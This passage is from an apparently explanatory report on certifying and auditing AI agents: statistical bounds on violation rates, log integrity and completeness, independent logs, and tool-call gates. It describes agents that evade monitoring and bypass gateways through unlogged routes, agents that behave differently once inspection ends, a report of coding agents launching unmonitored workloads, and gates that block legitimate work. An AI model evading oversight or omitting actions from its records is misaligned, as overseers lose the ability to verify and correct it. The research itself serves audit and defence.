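If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average.

| Violations found | Clean episodes needed to reach a score of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 332 |
| 1 | 586 |
| 2 | 840 |

If no violations occur, the firm needs 332 episodes instead of 299, but it can continue testing after a violation without invalidating the result. The ordinary test is equivalent to betting everything on a rate of zero. That bet reaches the required score after 299 clean episodes, but the first violation permanently reduces the score to zero.

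The guarantee does not require independent episodes, so Bhardwaj and colleagues use an e-process to certify multi-agent pipelines, where they had found that failures coincide. In their tests, the e-process's false rejection rate never exceeded 4.71%. However, the guarantee does require a hypothesis about each episode's risk given what happened before it. For the document agent, the hypothesis is that this risk is at least 1% in every episode. Rejecting it doesn't rule out an agent whose risk is near zero for most of the assessment and much higher in a few episodes.

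Directed inspection makes an overall rate hard to estimate, and an e-process doesn't solve that problem. Zhou and colleagues instead test two hypotheses. One is that the system performs well enough in every sizeable group of cases. The other is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group in which the system doesn't.

Rejecting the second hypothesis means that the system passed this particular audit. It supports the broader claim, that no such group exists, only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any group that did. In some of the reported tests, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. But a weak auditor can also reach a conclusion, and a pass from one is little evidence that no such group exists.

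### How low a rate can testing establish?

The number of clean episodes needed is inversely proportional to the target rate. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes are unsafe takes about 30,000 clean episodes read in full, or 300,000 if the review catches only a tenth of unsafe episodes. At that rate, a firm that runs 10,000 episodes a month could still have about one unsafe episode each month.

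Engineers argued about this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli considered control software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing until a single failure occurred would take over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

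They also considered whether engineers could shorten the test by repairing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement so far. For one program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also could not rely on several independently written versions of a program to correct one another, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

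Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of one command-and-control system, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 time units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing therefore improved reliability less than fourfold. They explain that common faults tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate. Better statistical models would not help much, because there is too little information.

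The same point applies to agents. If the firm starts by treating all unsafe rates as equally likely and then observes *n* clean episodes, the probability that the next *n* will all be clean is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), or roughly one half. A month without unsafe episodes is therefore weak evidence that the whole year will be clean.

Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception to this pessimism for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month but each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to 16 days. They considered this unrealistic for the control systems they had in mind. The exception might apply to an agent that handles a few long jobs a month and can be copied and run in parallel, although somebody still has to check the results.

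Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He worries that if safety standards don't call for quantification, companies that merely follow the standard will miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, does recommend statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

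Littlewood and Strigini also accept that statistical methods can accurately predict modest levels of reliability, and that combining different kinds of evidence can raise that level a little. The dispute is therefore mostly about how reliable the system must be. A few thousand well-checked episodes could show that a document agent breaks its policy less than once in a thousand jobs, but not that an agent with access to a power station meets an acceptable rate of one in a billion. The firm would need to restrict what the power station agent can do to show that it is safe enough.

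### When the future differs from the test

All these bounds describe the episodes the firm sampled from. To apply them to future work, the firm has to assume that the work and the agent will stay much the same, which predictions from past traces also require.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only relative to a particular environment, and that different users of the same operating system can have very different experiences.

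They warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain high confidence that the repair didn't. After any change to an agent, the earlier episodes remain relevant only to the extent that the firm has reason to believe the change didn't affect compliance.

The firm also has to assume that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Singh examines what a statistical certificate can establish when this assumption may be false. In his scheme, an evaluator chooses a reference rate, a higher rate to exclude and a permitted error probability. If the true rate stays at or above the excluded rate throughout the assessment, the probability that the evaluator issues a certificate is at most the permitted error probability. If the test budget runs out before the evidence is strong enough, the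 assessment is inconclusive.

The certificate doesn't give the probability that the system is safe or show that nobody has tampered with it. The excluded rate can also be very high. In some of Singh's experiments with simulated robots, the reference rate was 22.5% and the excluded rate was 88%. With enough trials, that test would certify a system with a constant failure rate of 50%. Excluding a rate one percentage point above a reference of 45% would have required about 23,000 trials on average, but the experiment had only 40.

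The main limitation is that the certificate covers only the period of assessment, and more trials would not remove it. Singh proves that if behaviour can change once inspection ends, no test confined to the assessment, however strict, can by itself rule out a higher rate of unsafe episodes afterwards.

A firm can respond by continuing to inspect episodes after it approves the agent and keeping the power to withdraw approval. In one of Singh's tests, continued monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The agents also carried out fewer tasks, because the monitor sometimes withdrew their permission to continue.

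## Whether the record contains every relevant action

After the firm reads 300 clean episodes in full, its upper bound on the violation rate is 1.0%, if any violation would have appeared in the log. If the agent's software omits the violating step from the log in half of the unsafe episodes, the chance *d* that a review flags an unsafe episode is at most 0.5, and the bound rises to 2.0%. If the software always omits that step, *d* is zero, and 300 clean logs are consistent with any violation rate.

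A log with a missing entry can look complete. Suppose the document agent's log has 199 entries and lacks only the external email at step 77. If the software numbers entries as it writes them, the numbers run from 1 to 199 without a break. The methods for checking traces with gaps don't help here, because using them requires knowing where steps could be missing.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete for a given policy if every action the policy covers has an entry.

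The usual protection for integrity is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. For each new entry *e*ₖ, the software computes

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ),

so each fingerprint depends on all the entries so far. If someone later edits entry 62, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them, so an auditor also needs a checkpoint, a copy of a recent fingerprint that another party holds. A digital signature shows who supplied the entries.

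*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. These protections apply only to entries that have been written. If the software never writes an entry for step 77, the chain links step 76 to step 78, and both the chain and the signature are still valid.

Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded transactions happened and whether the books are complete. They can start from the books for the first test, but for the second they start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and trace it into the books.

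Each entry also needs enough detail to check the policy against. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. They prove that if a field the policy requires is missing from every relevant entry, the policy is undecidable however many events the log contains.

### When the harness writes the only record

The harness that runs an agent usually also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model did this review by reading the source code. A second model, from another company, disagreed about one framework but also found none that fully met the standard.

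The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's harness write false records during runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs, because it protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true. A log kept outside the harness flagged all of them. This was the researchers' easiest test, since they knew in advance which records were false.

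They also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither it nor the refusal. This affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The omissions did not hide any actions that took effect, but they would matter to a reviewer who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

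Careful reading was a poor substitute for an outside log. Dai and colleagues made one hard-to-spot change in each of 115 records and asked readers whether each version had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

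Omissions were especially difficult to detect. When Claude Sonnet 5 was asked whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the model could detect the omissions.

### What the audited party's own log can support

Zhao and colleagues formalize this problem as a theorem. In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't change those records.

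The auditor applies a rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable" for a claim such as "every external email had prior approval". Zhao and colleagues prove that a sound rule never returns "supported" if a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Their proof uses the earlier argument about two episodes that leave the same record. For any history in which the claim is true, the rule cannot distinguish it from another history with one added violation that the audited party left out of its log.

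A rule that reads only the audited party's records always meets this condition. Adding signatures, hash chains or independent checkpoints of the party's entries doesn't change this, because these checks are valid in both histories.

The theorem's limit applies even to a firm whose own log is perfect, because the auditor cannot tell that it is perfect. The theorem therefore does not imply that the firm is hiding anything.

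Contradicting the claim takes less, since one external email with no entry in a complete independent log of approvals is enough.

The assumption that the party never invents actions is a simplification, since the harness in the aider test invented a sentence. A firm has little reason to invent a violation, but it might invent an approval. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept an approval only if an independent writer recorded it.

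### A constructed case about a month of email

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented case. They wrote the records themselves and ran no agent. In the case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" from its document agent. The researchers first narrow the claim to external emails with attachments in March. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before such an email goes out.

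Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The auditor then considers five situations:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent did |
| An email for which all three records agree on recipient and attachment | This email complied |
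| An email confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no approval in the server's complete log | This email violated the policy, so the whole claim is contradicted |
| An email with no approval on record, from an hour for which the server's log was lost | This email is undecidable |
| Four emails in the gateway's log, but only three in the agent's | The fourth email is undecidable |

The server logged the approval for the compliant email at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to an approval, not just this one.

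In the third situation, the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account. The policy requires an approval from the authorization server, so the confirmation doesn't count, even if the user wanted to send the email.

In the last situation, the agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain, which support its integrity, but it may be incomplete because it lacks an email that the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same mail account. If the agent did send it, the log covers 75% of these emails. To find out, the auditor would need another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent each message.

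Making the claim checkable also made it narrower. It no longer covers emails without attachments, so the claim about March could be true even if the document agent leaked its confidential summary by pasting it into the body of an email.

### Comparing two records

An auditor with an independent log can compare it with the agent's log. An event that appears only in the independent log points to an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's log points to a fabricated or altered entry. Dai and colleagues built an independent log at two places that a harness has to use. One part recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other recorded the programs that ran and the files that changed.

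Their most convincing test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and they set all the comparison rules in advance. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 original records, the check for fabrications raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions flagged 15 records, all because of SWE-agent's dropped calls. An earlier test on other records detected 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less clear. The rules set in advance flagged 37 of 115 original records, and the researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions, which they wrote partly after reading the records.

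Keeping two parts of the log also helped when the harness gave false results to the model as well. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change a failing test result to a passing one before the model received it, so the false result also entered the log of model traffic. The other part of the log recorded that the test program had exited with an error, which showed that the result was false in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

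The outside log can also be incomplete, because it omits the text of a run's last tool output if the harness never sends that output to the model. It also depends on an honest operator, although the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that all of them matched. The runs lasted at most seven minutes and took place in a sandbox whose only network connection went through the logging software. A firm whose agents work for days on its ordinary network would have to close more routes around that software.

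### Reconstructing a missing log

If no second log exists, an auditor may be able to recover some information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues tested a method that gives each agent's choice of words a faint statistical pattern based on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which part of a text, even without names or turn boundaries. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent and mostly recovered the order of the agents' contributions.

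In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution scores fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored 0% to 4.2%. If each agent had written the same amount, random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the higher scores would be close to chance if they measured plain accuracy. But the other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the measure is stricter than plain accuracy.

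Nian and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the method helps establish who was responsible for a text, but can't check a policy or repair a falsified log. If someone outside the firm produced a copy of the leaked summary, the pattern could show that the document agent wrote it, but not whether the agent sent it or had read the confidential file first. The firm also has to embed the pattern while the agent is working, so the method can't help with an ordinary run whose log is already lost.

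### Why a list of passed checks is not enough

A firm might try to save space by recording only whether each action passed a check. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that these pass-or-fail signals can't identify which behaviours are permitted if each check considers one action by itself but permission depends on the whole run. Some permitted run and some forbidden run will then both pass every check, so nothing computed from the signals can distinguish them.

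For example, the document agent breaks the policy if it reads a confidential document and then sends an external email, but complies if it sends the email before reading the document. Both episodes produce 200 passes because each action is acceptable by itself.

The result does not apply when the policy is exactly what the checks test. If the firm bans only deletions, 200 passes from a check for deletions show that the episode complied. A gate that keeps the state of a policy automaton, or a list of known payees, takes earlier actions into account, so Fernandez overstates the case in arguing that every practical enforcement system evaluates actions individually.

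One of Fernandez's simulations shows the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is. Over 300 steps, an agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% of actions in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, and the checks reported no violations. They could not have reported any, because the agent had no access to the forbidden tools and never came near the delegation limit.

### Sending every relevant action through one gateway

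An independent log only needs to contain the actions that determine whether an episode complies with the policy. Let *G* be the types of those actions, and let *e*|*G* be the sequence of them in an episode *e*, with the fields the policy requires. If the auditor has a complete record of *e*|*G*, every episode that fits the record contains the same relevant actions. Those episodes either all comply or all violate the policy, so the verdict can't be "undecided" once the episode has ended.

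For the document agent, *G* consists of confidential reads and external sends. The record would contain only steps 62 and 77, and the other 198 steps would not affect the verdict. If every action in *G* has to pass through one gateway, the gateway can provide this record, subject to several conditions:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| No relevant action can bypass the gateway | The agent uploads the file with a shell command |
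| The gateway logs every relevant action during the episode | It loses an hour of its log |
| The log has the fields the policy requires | It omits the file's confidentiality label |
| The agent and its operators can't change the log | The agent's account can edit the log file |
| The auditor can link each action to the episode | A person uses the agent's mail account |
| The order of the actions is clear | Two systems log them with different clocks |

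The last condition matters if the file store and the mail gateway keep separate logs. Suppose the file store logs the read at 10:02:10 and the mail gateway logs the email at 10:02:14, but their clocks could differ by ten seconds. The agent may have sent the email first, so whether it broke the policy is undecided even though both logs are complete. A single gateway that numbers both actions avoids this problem.

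Bypasses are harder to rule out. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a detailed log of how information moves through an agent's harness. They assume that the harness can be trusted, and they acknowledge that an attacker could steer the agent to an unlogged route or flood the log with events. They also note that ordinary traces miss what happens when a harness stores or reloads information. If the document agent received confidential text from a saved note instead of the original file, a gateway that covered only the file store would record no confidential read.

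An auditor cannot assume that gaps in the record are random. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had launched several workloads without monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to recording every tool call. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gate that checks each call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model usually takes at least a second to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record, but a gate like this records the text of a shell command and may not record everything the command does.

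### What one tool-call gate stopped and missed

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a gate that applies rules drawn from a written policy. A language model drafts the rules once, and a program then repairs or rejects faulty drafts. One faulty draft would have blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. While the agent works, the gate checks each tool call using only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the user approved it.

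The researchers tested the gate on simulated airline and retail customer service and measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| Task | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 state-changing calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

Many of the violations without the gate were changes the user had not confirmed. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate are much lower, at 36.8% and 13.6%, but the gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. In the airline test, the agent also made far fewer changes because the gate refused 226 attempts. This did not obviously reduce task completion, which was 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

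The gate can enforce only the rules it has. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that had not been turned into rules, including one on where refunds could go. Yu and colleagues could still count these violations because the transcripts contained every call that reached the simulated shop's systems. A complete log is useful even when the gate's rules are incomplete, because an auditor can check it later against better rules.

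Other omissions are harder to fix. The gate examines tool calls, so it can't enforce a rule about what the agent says to the user. In one set of attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which required no tool call. In another case, the agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The gate let the email through because the policy prohibited sending such details only if the user hadn't mentioned the address.

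The gate also blocked legitimate work. When there was no attack, it reduced task completion from 79.2% to 70.8% in a banking test and from 90.5% to 14.3% in an office messaging test. Completion fell most where agents had to act on names or addresses they found by reading, because the gate treated these as targets the user had not chosen.

No fixed rule of this kind could enforce a ban on sending paraphrased confidential content. But if the gateway stored the text of every outgoing message, a reviewer could compare the document agent's few external emails with the confidential files it had read, instead of reviewing all 200 steps.
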